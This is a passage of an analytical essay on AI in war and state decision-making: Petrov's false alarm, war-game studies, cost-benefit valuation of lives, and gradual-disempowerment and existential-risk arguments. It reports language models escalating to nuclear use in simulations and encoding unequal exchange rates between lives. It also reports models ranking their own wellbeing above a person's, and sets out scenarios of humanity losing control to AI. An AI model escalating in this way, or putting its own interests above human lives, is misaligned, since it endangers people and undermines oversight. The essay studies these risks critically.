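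Minab can support the same argument. Recent satellite images may well show children in a school's yard. Software could compare 1,000 sets of coordinates with fresh images, maps and school websites in a morning, which no staff could do. It could also hold back any target whose data were more than a few months old until somebody had checked it again. Keating reports that Palantir has since changed its system to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation.

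Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He said that if AI merely copies what the military already does, it can produce such errors faster. He cares less about whether a person or a machine decides than about whether anybody examines the results afterwards. He also said that militaries don't get features that protect civilians because they rarely ask for them.

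AI could plausibly spare civilians, but somebody would have to order and pay for software that does this. To find out whether existing systems do, a military would have to investigate what its strikes hit and compare the share of civilians among those killed with and without AI. Neither the United States nor Israel has published such a comparison.

### Petrov's decision

People who want a human in charge of nuclear weapons often cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received signals from early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile and, within minutes, four more.

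Petrov's job was to assess the warning and pass it up a chain that ended with the Soviet leadership; he could not launch anything himself. By his own account, he telephoned his superiors and told them the alarm was false, although Keating writes that he decided not to alert them. Petrov was right about the alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile exhaust.

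He gave several reasons. He expected a surprise attack to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense to him. The satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it. The ground radars showed nothing, although they could not yet have detected missiles so far away. He later admitted that he had been unsure and had put the chances at about even.

The argument from five missiles can be written as a calculation. Suppose that, before counting the missiles, a real attack and a false alarm seem equally likely. Suppose also that 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with about five missiles, while half of all false alarms look like that. These numbers are invented, but they show the method:

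probability of a real attack = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.5) ≈ 2 per cent

A computer could do this calculation instantly if somebody had programmed it to check for the pattern of a real attack. The designers of the Soviet system had programmed it only to detect launches. Petrov knew how a real attack would look, and he was free to use that knowledge.

Petrov's success is a strong argument against launching weapons automatically on a computer's warning, because an automatic system would have acted on those reflections. It is weak evidence that people are reliable in general. Even if officers made the right call in only one of every 20 such alarms, there would be a 5 per cent chance of success in a single case. The record is also skewed, because if an officer had made the opposite choice and set off a nuclear war, few people would have survived to discuss it. Petrov thought that some of his colleagues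 would have reported an attack.

Petrov was right to overrule the computer in 1983, but in 1988 the crew of the *Vincennes*, under pressure, misread correct information from theirs. Meehl wanted offices to record whether decisions to overrule a prediction turned out right, but nuclear warnings are too rare for anyone to build up such a record. It helps whoever has to decide to have independent sources of evidence, such as satellites and radar that fail for different reasons, and enough time to compare them.

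### What the United States and China agreed

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the White House, they also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Their affirmation was a political statement, without a treaty or any means of inspection.

The commitment covers one very important decision but does not mention early-warning systems, intelligence analysis or conventional weapons. The false report about the Chinese ship therefore fell outside it, even though one of CNN's sources thought the episode could have led to a war between two nuclear powers. A president who approved a launch within minutes because an AI system had warned of an attack would still comply with the commitment. He would be in a worse position than Petrov to judge the warning if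 he could not see the data or had no reason to doubt the system.

Still, the statement rules out automatic launch, the arrangement whose danger Petrov's case shows most clearly. Rivals also rarely agree to limit a technology in which each fears falling behind. In September 2026, according to Global Issues, the United States proposed a channel for it and China to notify each other of AI incidents that might threaten national security. It could help if a false report had already led to a boarding, provided that the government at fault had discovered its mistake by then.

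In the same month, the three senators criticised the Trump administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, which had set rules for the government's use of AI in national security. A framework issued with the memorandum in 2024 had gone further than the statement in Lima. It required agencies to keep a person involved in actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

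### Language models in war games

Nobody can test a language model in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers use simulations. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) describes a simulation of eight fictional nations, all controlled by the same model. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, which ranged from negotiating to a full nuclear attack. Each game lasted 14 days and began in peacetime, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. The researchers tested five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4 without its safety training, Claude 2 and Llama 2) and ran each starting situation ten times per model.

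"Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" scored the actions of five language models playing nations in a simulated conflict. A peaceful gesture earned −2 points, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and a nuclear strike 60. All five models tended to escalate, often in ways that were hard to predict, and they built up arms even when the game began in peace. GPT-3.5 was the most extreme of the models with safety training. Its average score in the peaceful scenario rose from about 10 to about 26. Nuclear strikes were rare. The version of GPT-4 without safety training once explained one by saying: "We have it! Let's use it."

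The scores depend partly on the researchers' scale, which counts five non-violent escalations as equal to one nuclear strike. Someone who thinks nuclear war is incomparably worse would choose other numbers and might rank the models differently. All five models are also long obsolete, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. More fundamentally, no people played the game, so readers can't tell whether the models were unusually aggressive or the game encouraged aggression.

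Another 2024 experiment, *Human vs. Machine*, filled that gap. Max Lamparth and colleagues, including Schneider, gave teams made up of 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China. They also had language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, simulate teams in the same crisis. The models and the experts agreed on much of the overall response but differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. How aggressive they were depended on the model and on whether it decided directly or first wrote out a discussion among the players.

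In those discussions, the imaginary advisers agreed with one another in what the researchers called "farcical harmony". Telling a model that all its players were pacifists, or that they were aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to its choices. A real team that included a pacifist would have argued, and one reason to consult several people before a war is that somebody may object.

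In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

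At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning smaller ones intended for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the 21 games. In 76 per cent, players threatened strategic nuclear attack, meaning attack on the enemy's homeland. All-out attacks were rare. No model ever chose any of the ladder's eight forms of concession, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, which is worrying because real nuclear crises have deadlines.

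The models played skilfully. They bluffed, tracked whether an opponent had kept its word and reasoned about how they looked to the other side, so an inability to think ahead does not explain the results.

But 95 per cent is not an estimate of how often a real crisis would turn nuclear with AI involved. Twenty-one games among three models is a small sample, and no experts played the same game for comparison. Payne also built in accidents, which in 86 per cent of the games pushed an action further than the model had chosen. A model may treat a fictional crisis as a contest to be won, as people playing board games do, and it has been trained on a great deal of Cold War strategy focused on escalation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all since released stronger models, which may escalate more or less than these did.

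No government is known to have given a language model control of nuclear weapons. Payne's models played leaders, but in practice models are much more likely to advise leaders. A government would need to know whether such advice changes what people do. Researchers could put experienced officials through the same crisis, give a randomly chosen half of them an AI adviser, and plant a false report about a ship's cargo in the adviser's briefing. They could then count how many officials asked to see the ship's manifest.

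## Does optimisation devalue human life?

Some people who say that optimisation devalues human life object to trading lives for other gains, because this turns lives into quantities. Commanders make such a trade when they decide how many civilians a strike may kill, as Israeli officers said theirs did for Lavender's targets. Governments trade lives for money when they decide how safe to make a road. Other people mean that humans will come to seem worth less as machines outperform them. The two complaints need separate answers, because officials priced lives long before they had AI, and machines could outperform everyone in a country that never priced a life.

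### Price and dignity

Immanuel Kant gave the classic statement of the objection to pricing lives. In *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he wrote that everything has either a price or a dignity. An equivalent can replace anything that has a price, as a new kettle replaces a broken one, but whatever has dignity has no equivalent. Kant thought persons have dignity because they can give themselves moral principles and act on them.

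An optimiser that maximises a single total has to convert everything it counts into one unit. This is easy when the planners of an ambulance service add up minutes, but harder when a town council can afford either a hospice or a library. The philosopher Joseph Raz discussed a test for such cases in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose the council thinks that neither is better. If the two were equal in value, adding ten books to the library would make it the better choice. If the council still can't say that the library is better, then the two were not equal, and no pair of numbers can represent the council's view. Sceptics reply that the council may just be unsure of the values, though it has to choose in either case.

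Giving each life an infinite value would not rescue Kant's idea. One infinite value is as large as a thousand of them added together, so an optimiser would rank saving one person equal to saving a thousand. A government also could not spend without limit on crash barriers, because it would have no money left for hospitals.

Dignity works better as a limit on how people may treat one another. Kant held that nobody may use a person merely as a means. A surgeon who killed one patient to give his organs to five others would break this rule, even though more people would survive. A transport ministry with a limited budget does not use anyone this way when it compares how many deaths two safety measures would prevent, so Kant's rule does not forbid the comparison.

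### The value of a statistical life

Economists make such comparisons with the "value of a statistical life". The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* defines it as the extra cost people would bear for safety improvements that together reduce the expected number of deaths by one. Suppose a woman would pay $1,000 to cut her annual risk of death by 1 in 10,000. Ten thousand people like her would together pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death among them, so her value of a statistical life is $10 million.

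The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department keeps up to date, currently sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. Suppose a rule on lorry brakes would cost $100 million and its only benefit would be to prevent deaths.

| Expected deaths prevented | Value of the benefit | Benefit minus cost | Result |
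|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $85.2 million | −$14.8 million | Fails |
| 7 | $99.4 million | −$0.6 million | Fails |
| 8 | $113.6 million | +$13.6 million | Passes |

The rule breaks even at just over seven deaths (100 / 14.2), so an analyst who raises the forecast from seven to eight reverses the result.

The figure comes mainly from studies of wages, which estimate how much more employers have to pay people for dangerous work. The department admits that workers may misjudge the risks. Workers may also accept little extra pay for danger because they have no better offer, in which case the figure partly measures their lack of choice.

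The department says that the figure does not measure "the valuation of life as such", only the value of reducing risks. This is a fair answer to part of Kant's objection. Hardly anyone would agree to certain death for $14.2 million, and the department warns in its guidance that the figure does not apply to large risks. But the answer is less helpful when one group bears the risk and another gets the money. The amount that workers elsewhere accept for taking risks does not show that a factory's neighbours have agreed to sell their safety to its owners.

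The department uses the same value for everyone, whatever their age or income. This is a policy choice, and other agencies have chosen differently. In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) caused an outcry by applying a "senior discount" to people over 65. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission told its analysts to test rules with a value of $26 million for each child, twice the adult figure. Under that test, a rule costing $100 million would have passed if it saved either four children or eight adults.

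The commission withdrew this guidance in February 2026, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2026). It said that the evidence came from only four surveys, including ones of parents in Milan and Orlando, and that a person's value would suddenly halve at 18. It also feared that the higher figure would look like a way to justify rules it already wanted. The commission had published its number, which allowed the economist W. Kip Viscusi to object in writing that there was no sound rationale for the change.

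### Lives without a price

Defenders of pricing argue that every safety decision implies a price. Officials who reject a $100 million rule that would prevent eight deaths have decided that preventing each death is not worth $12.5 million. If they then approve another $100 million rule that would prevent two deaths, they have accepted a price of $50 million for each death prevented. The first rule would have saved six more people for the same money, but without the calculation, people might not notice.

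A benefit that isn't given a monetary value can also be left out of the total. Joselow's *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026), published in the *New York Times* on 12 January, reported that the EPA planned to stop calculating the monetary value of the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reported that the change had first appeared in a preliminary version of a rule on power plant emissions. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) identifies the final rule as one for stationary combustion turbines. In the accompanying analysis, the EPA said its old methods had often given the public "false precision and confidence".

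The agency's administrator, Lee Zeldin, replied that it "will still be considering lives saved when setting pollution limits". A spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that declining to put a monetary value on health effects did not mean ignoring them. The *Times* headline overstated the agency's declared policy, because the EPA had not announced that a life was worth nothing and the change covered only two pollutants.

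But the reply is unconvincing for the turbine rule. The EPA promised to keep quantifying emissions, but an official can't tell from tonnes of soot alone how many people will die. According to Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments*, the rule change included no analysis of health benefits. Anyone who adds up the dollars in an analysis that omits those benefits counts the lives saved as zero, whatever the agency intends.

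Uncertainty is a poor reason for leaving the figure out. If a rule might prevent between 4 and 20 deaths, its benefit at $14.2 million per death is between $56.8 million and $284 million. Omitting the figure treats the benefit as zero, which is outside that range. The Department of Transportation deals with uncertainty about the value of a life by asking analysts for high and low estimates.

Business groups have a different complaint. According to the law firm Bracewell (2026), its lawyer Jeff Holmstead told the *Times* that these groups think the government gives too much weight to reductions in fine particles when it sets limits on other pollutants, such as mercury. A mercury rule might pass mainly because it also reduces soot. Critics can reasonably ask whether Congress meant a mercury law for that purpose, but the rule would still prevent fatal heart attacks by reducing soot.

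The journalist Umair Irfan wrote that the EPA was changing its math "to favor polluters over people", but the published wording does not prove that motive. Economists outside the agency can still do the calculation. In November, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that the extra air pollution from repealing standards for cars and power plants meant about $780 billion in lost benefits. In this case the danger is the opposite of the one critics of calculation describe, because officials made lives easier to overlook by calculating less.

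### How language models trade lives

Language models may also value some lives more than others, but nobody publishes these relative values. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to infer them from the answers of 23 models. They described two outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in two countries, and the model had to say which it would prefer by answering "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and reversed the order of the options, because some models tend to pick the same letter regardless of what it stands for.

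They then looked for scores that would explain the answers. Each outcome has an average score μ, and its score varies around that average with standard deviation σ. The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the number in the brackets. If *x* has an average score 1 higher than *y* and both standard deviations are 1, the number is 0.71 and the model chooses *x* about 76 per cent of the time.

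To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country:

utility of saving *N* lives = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

Suppose *a* is 1 for both the United States and Japan, and *b* is 2.3 higher for Japan. One Japanese life then has the same score as e^2.3, or about 10, American lives. They found roughly this ratio in GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They also found that one atheist's life scored the same as about 10 Christian lives, and that the model's own wellbeing scored higher than that of a middle-class American.

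The larger models had more coherent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. The scores also changed little when the researchers translated the questions, reworded them or surrounded them with irrelevant software logs. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that the models had developed value systems, including biases a model might deny if asked directly.

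In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that the forced choice had produced the bias. When they gave GPT-4o the option of answering "no preference", it chose that for every pair of the 11 countries they tested. When they removed the option, it again ranked some countries above others. They did not calculate exchange rates, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

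Mazeika and colleagues partly answered this objection by reversing the order of the options and averaging the answers. If a model with no preference always picks "A", this counts as a tie. GPT-4o's neutral answer shows that it endorses equality when it can, but not that it would be impartial if it had to choose. Similarly, an employer who says he treats all applicants alike may show a bias when he has only one job to offer.

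The setting also affects which outcomes a model prefers. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models compare outcomes while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The broad order hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings. But for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across settings was 2.47 times the lowest, and the rate between money and human lives varied by a factor of 1.89. In the school essay setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur, but it did so for none of them in the news, Reddit and no-task settings.

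Part of the instability comes from the formula. In the example of Japan and the United States, a gap in *b* of 1.6 instead of 2.3 would give a rate of 5, and a gap of 3 would give a rate of 20. So "ten American lives for one Japanese life" describes one model under one set of questions, not a fixed belief. Still, a rate of 10 reduced by a factor of 2.47 would be about 4, which is far from equal treatment.

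Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models act on such rankings. They found coherent rankings in seven newer models, then gave the models writing tasks framed as a competition. If a model's work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked high or low. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome would be funded. The judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers urged a model to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time.

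This is some reassurance that models are not secretly working towards the survival of favoured nationalities, but it is less reassuring about delegating decisions to them. If a hospital asks a model which of two patients should get its last bed, the model's choice can do harm even if the model has no motive. A patient's chances might even depend on whether the request looks like a memo or a form. Before using such a model, the hospital could submit the same cases in the format it will use in practice, changing only the patients' nationality or religion, and see whether the answers change.

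### Vallor's objection to "superhuman"

People can also come to seem worth less without anyone trading their lives. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor blames the habit of calling AI "superhuman". She argues that a superhuman being has human powers and more. Superman qualifies because he loves, grieves and doubts as well as flying, whereas nobody calls a cheetah superhuman for outrunning us. In her view, AI systems have no consciousness, empathy or moral intelligence, so calling them superhuman implies that these were never an important part of being human, and reduces a human being to someone who completes tasks.

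Vallor thinks OpenAI reduces the idea further. Its charter defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which leaves out everything without a market price, such as playing with one's child. She connects this with the older industrial habit of seeing workers as inefficient machines, to be thrown away when better ones arrive. Her complaint is close to Heidegger's that people are treated as stock.

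At a conference in September 2023, Vallor asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a machine without empathy or self-reflection could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. By her account, he interrupted with "You don't think that your brain is a machine?" and then asked why silicon could not perform the same computations. Vallor accepted that the brain might be some kind of computer, but she was shocked that he would not grant, at least at first, that human intelligence goes far beyond what AI tools can do. Bengio later returned to her question in a more conciliatory tone, but she felt he still did not grant the point.

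The two were partly answering different questions. Bengio was defending the possibility that machines could do whatever brains do. That would not mean that human beings only perform tasks, since pain still matters to the person who has it even if neurons compute it. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio writes of "superhuman capabilities" such as reasoning and understanding causes. Someone who warns that people may lose control of machines needs a word for machines that outperform people, whether or not the machines feel anything. Chess players have called programs superhuman for years without thinking less of one another.

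Vallor's description of AI as a generator of predictable words is also out of date, now that models prove famous conjectures. This progress makes her worry more urgent, because anyone who measures people by their performance on tasks will find more and more tasks on which AI outperforms people.

Vallor's claim that such talk "slowly corrodes our own self-understanding" is psychological, and the evidence is mixed. In *The AI Effect* (2023), Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin found that people who had read about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human. Vallor hopes for a similar effect, and cites the philosopher Albert Borgmann's observation that people came to cherish cooking after the microwave oven made it unnecessary.

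In *AI-Induced Dehumanization*, Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill found that when machines seemed to have social and emotional abilities, people saw other people as less human and were more willing to mistreat them. The effect was weaker when a machine seemed to have only cognitive abilities. If that result holds up, a chatbot that imitates affection may harm how people see one another more than a program that proves theorems does.

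### Worth that does not depend on ability

Vallor defends human beings by listing what they can do that machines cannot. Her argument is therefore vulnerable if machines acquire those abilities, and it offers little defence of a person in a coma who has lost them. The Vatican avoids both difficulties in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that two of its departments issued in January 2025. Like Vallor, *Antiqua et Nova* warns against valuing people by the work they can perform. But it holds that a person's worth comes from being created in the image of God and does not depend on skills, achievements or success, so an unborn child, an unconscious patient and a suffering old man all have it in full.

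Two days after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that developments in AI posed new challenges for the defence of human dignity, justice and labour. He compared these developments with the industrial revolution that Pope Leo XIII had faced.

Kant's account is less secure here than the Vatican's, because he based dignity on a capacity for morality that a newborn baby does not yet have. If a machine ever acquired that capacity, a Kantian might have to grant it dignity too. But dignity in Kant's sense has no equivalent and people do not compete for it, so granting it to a machine would not reduce anyone's.

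Readers who don't believe in God need another basis for equal worth. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) simply states that all human beings are born "free and equal in dignity and rights". Some philosophers instead base moral importance on having a life that can go well or badly for the one living it. This basis covers the baby and the old man, though perhaps not someone who has permanently lost consciousness.

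### What people lose when machines outperform them

Even if a person's worth did depend on ability, a better machine would not reduce it. A chess player who loses to a program is as good as she was before the game, and only her rank has changed. Being outperformed lowers a person's worth only if worth depends on rank, and that view would have absurd results. A man would become more valuable when a cleverer neighbour died, and a surgeon's skill would already make her patients worth less.

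Income is different because, as Kant himself wrote, skill and diligence in work have a market price. Suppose a firm can rent a system that does all of a bookkeeper's work for $5,000 a year. If the firm cares only about cost, it will not pay her more than that for the same work, however good she is. She may find a better job elsewhere, but if systems can do most other jobs as cheaply, threatening to resign or strike will give her little bargaining power. She may also lose standing among people who respect one another mainly for their work.

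Officials can treat such a loss of income as lowering the value of her life. In the 1960s and 1970s, American analysts measured the value of saving someone by the person's expected earnings. By that method, saving a bookkeeper whose pay fell from $60,000 to $5,000 would have been worth a twelfth as much as before. Analysts moved away from it because families do not love people mainly for what they can earn.

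The present method still depends on income, because poorer people can pay less for safety, and the Department of Transportation adjusts its figure as real incomes change. Studies it has used suggest that a 1 per cent change in income changes the value of a statistical life by about 0.5 to 1 per cent. If AI makes people richer, the figure will rise. If it made incomes fall by 20 per cent, $14.2 million would become roughly $11.4 million to $12.8 million. At the lower value, the brake rule that prevents eight deaths would have a benefit of only about $91 million and would fail the cost-benefit test, unless officials decided not to reduce the figure when incomes fell.

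## Would the loss of human judgement be an existential catastrophe?

If a government lowers the value of a statistical life, a safety rule may fail its test and people may die who would otherwise have lived. Humanity survives, and the next government can raise the figure again. An existential catastrophe means extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Critics who expect calculation to end that way need several further steps, which they seldom write down. Their argument might run:

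1. Optimising systems take over the decisions that most affect people's lives.
2. The objectives of these systems leave out some of what matters.
3. People lose the ability to notice the omissions or correct them.
4. This loss is worldwide and permanent.
5. A worldwide and permanent loss of this kind is an existential catastrophe.

The conclusion follows only if all five premises are true, so one weak premise can make it unlikely. Suppose someone accepts premise 5 as a definition and gives each of the others an 80 per cent chance of being true, provided the ones before it are. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. If she gives premise 4 only a 5 per cent chance, the probability falls to 0.8³ × 0.05, or about 2.6 per cent, which is much lower but still alarming. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step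 of such a pathway does not automatically support the rest.

Premise 1 is already partly true. Robodebt calculated who owed money, and Cigna's doctors signed a computer's denials in batches. But cabinets and courts still make most of the largest decisions, so the premise is mainly a forecast. It is a reasonable one as long as machines keep improving and saving their users money.

Premise 2 is almost certainly true. Any objective that someone can write down leaves something out, as the ambulance planners' objective left out a limit on the village's wait. But human officials overlook things too, and an omission does lasting harm only if nobody corrects it. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that people will lose the ability to correct such omissions.

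### Collapse by accumulation

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes two routes to catastrophe. On the decisive route, a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Bostrom's paperclip machine is the usual example. Kasirzadeh also mentions one attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis takes over the earth's resources to build supercomputers.

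On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions weaken society until another shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where no single emission makes much difference. A fault in one system, such as a trading program, spreads to others that depend on it, which may amplify it. Beyond some threshold, the whole network changes abruptly.

Her scenario, the "perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake recordings have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals take over household devices, including refrigerators, and use them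 to attack power grids. Governments watch people so closely that many censor themselves.

Society survives all this until an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. After years of fabricated news, people trust one another too little to restore order together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh anticipates the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that harm can spread worldwide, but trade and schooling resumed afterwards. Connections also help with recovery, since an undamaged region can send engineers and spare parts. Her scenario does much more to explain why civilisation would collapse than why it would never recover.

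The scenario also supports the general idea of accumulative risk better than the particular worry about calculation. Much of the harm comes from crime, unemployment and war, although manipulation and distrust also damage people's ability to judge a situation together.

### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a second account of how people could lose control. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, they argue that humanity could lose its influence without a collapse, while the economy grows and each machine does what its owner asked.

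Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people to run, which gives people some leverage even when nobody consults them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to underrate because no society has ever been without it.

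In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and workers have received around 60 per cent of national income for over a century. A woman can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want her money, and she has money largely because somebody needs her work. If AI does her work more cheaply, she loses her wages and her influence over what firms produce. Firms will then produce for whoever can still pay, and in time their main customers may be other automated firms buying computers and electricity.

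States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need encouraged governments to educate their citizens and extend political rights. They contrast such governments with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. Suppose a government collects £100 billion a year, of which £80 billion comes from wages. If a tenth of workers went on strike for the year, the government would lose 8 per cent of its revenue. If AI later raised the total to £200 billion and wages supplied only £5 billion of it, the same strike would cost the government 0.25 per cent of its revenue.

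A government also needs police and soldiers who will obey. In August 1991, hard-line Soviet plotters sent tanks into Moscow, but some units changed sides and nobody stormed the Russian parliament. An automated force would obey unless its designers had built in something like human scruples.

Culture has also depended on people to pass on customs and beliefs. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, select and increasingly consume cultural material, a harmful ideology could outlast the people it harms. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", a volatile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. People posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could bring out a similar character in other companies' models.

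### How competition removes the need

Human judgement can be lost without anyone intending it. If one insurer pays people to check every decision and its rival does not, the rival can charge less and answer faster. The careful insurer must then cut its checks or lose customers. Kulveit and colleagues add that a firm can copy an AI system but must train each new employee, and owes minimum wages and payroll taxes only for employees. Young people also have less reason to spend years learning a job that a machine may soon do. States face the same pressure from rival states, especially in war.

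If the economy stopped serving people, voters could tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens who once paid for the government would then live on payments from it, giving it more power over them when it needed them least. Companies that grew rich from automation could meanwhile spend money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and win rules that made them richer still. People who got their news and advice from AI might find it harder to organise against the government or the companies. A loss in the economy thus leads to losses in politics and culture, which make the economic loss harder to reverse.

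Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than today but control less and less of what happens. In the absolute case, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials until people struggle to meet basic needs, which could end in human extinction.

Even if every system decided better than the person it replaced, people would lose the leverage that came from being needed. Evidence that formulas predict better than clinicians therefore does not weaken this argument, although it does weaken any defence of human judgement based on accuracy.

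The argument depends on how far being needed has protected people, and the historical evidence is mixed. Plantation owners needed enslaved workers and treated them atrociously. Many governments support pensioners and severely disabled people who will never work again. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one despite its large oil revenues. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners have votes and working children, and that Norway still needs its workforce. Being needed seems to be one of several protections, and without it people would rely more on the others.

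A related objection is that institutions escaped human purposes long before AI. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Leggett, who describes corporations as machines that pursue returns on capital far more effectively than individual capitalists, sometimes at the expense of human welfare. People have lived with corporations for centuries without an existential catastrophe. *Gradual Disempowerment* replies that even the worst institutions of the past needed people to run them, and eventually broke down if they failed to meet basic human needs. A tobacco company needs living smokers and human staff, but an automated firm that traded only with other automated firms would need neither.

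### Would people notice and resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds it implausible that the slide towards catastrophe in both accounts would meet so little effective opposition. He objects that they include feedback that makes the risks grow but none that would slow their growth, such as political movements against AI. People also act on what they expect. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and fear of advanced AI could likewise cause an upheaval before the AI exists. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

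Jedlička overstates the omission a little, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they propose countermeasures. Governments could track the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, require human oversight of critical ones, and tax AI revenues to pay for human participation. But each measure reduces profit or efficiency to some extent, which gives firms and countries a reason to evade it, and Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Jedlička is still right that people wouldn't necessarily lose a difficult struggle. But his alternative is a major social conflict, which could bring disasters of its own.

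It is also easy to put off dealing with gradual losses. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Sahoo (2026) imagines governments around 2049 that rush to rescue industries about to collapse while people's role in the economy slowly shrinks. Elections still take place, but representatives ratify what algorithms recommend. Sahoo presents this decline with far more certainty than anyone can justify, but governments do often neglect slow problems for urgent ones.

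Robodebt gives some support to each side. Its critics forced the government to stop averaging incomes, but that took about four years, even though the faulty calculation was a simple division. If similar systems had also handled the appeals and written the legal advice, fewer people would have been in a position to object.

### Would the loss be permanent?

People who lost control of their institutions might still regain it. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and every realistic means of restoring it. Delegating decisions to AI does not by itself meet that definition, because people may still have the right to decide, other systems to turn to and institutions that can change the arrangement. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly defines humanity's control as a collective capacity to set and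 reset the goals that determine its future.

Permanence is a very demanding condition. If people who have lost control have a 5 per cent chance of regaining it in each decade, the probability that they are still without it is 60 per cent after a century (0.95¹⁰) and 0.6 per cent after a thousand years (0.95¹⁰⁰). Centuries of subjection would be a terrible wrong, but humanity would very probably regain control with most of its future ahead of it.

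The result is different if recovery becomes harder over time. If the chance of recovery halves every decade, from 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on, the probability of ever regaining control is only about 10 per cent. Anyone who argues that the loss would be an existential catastrophe therefore has to explain why the chance of recovery would keep shrinking.

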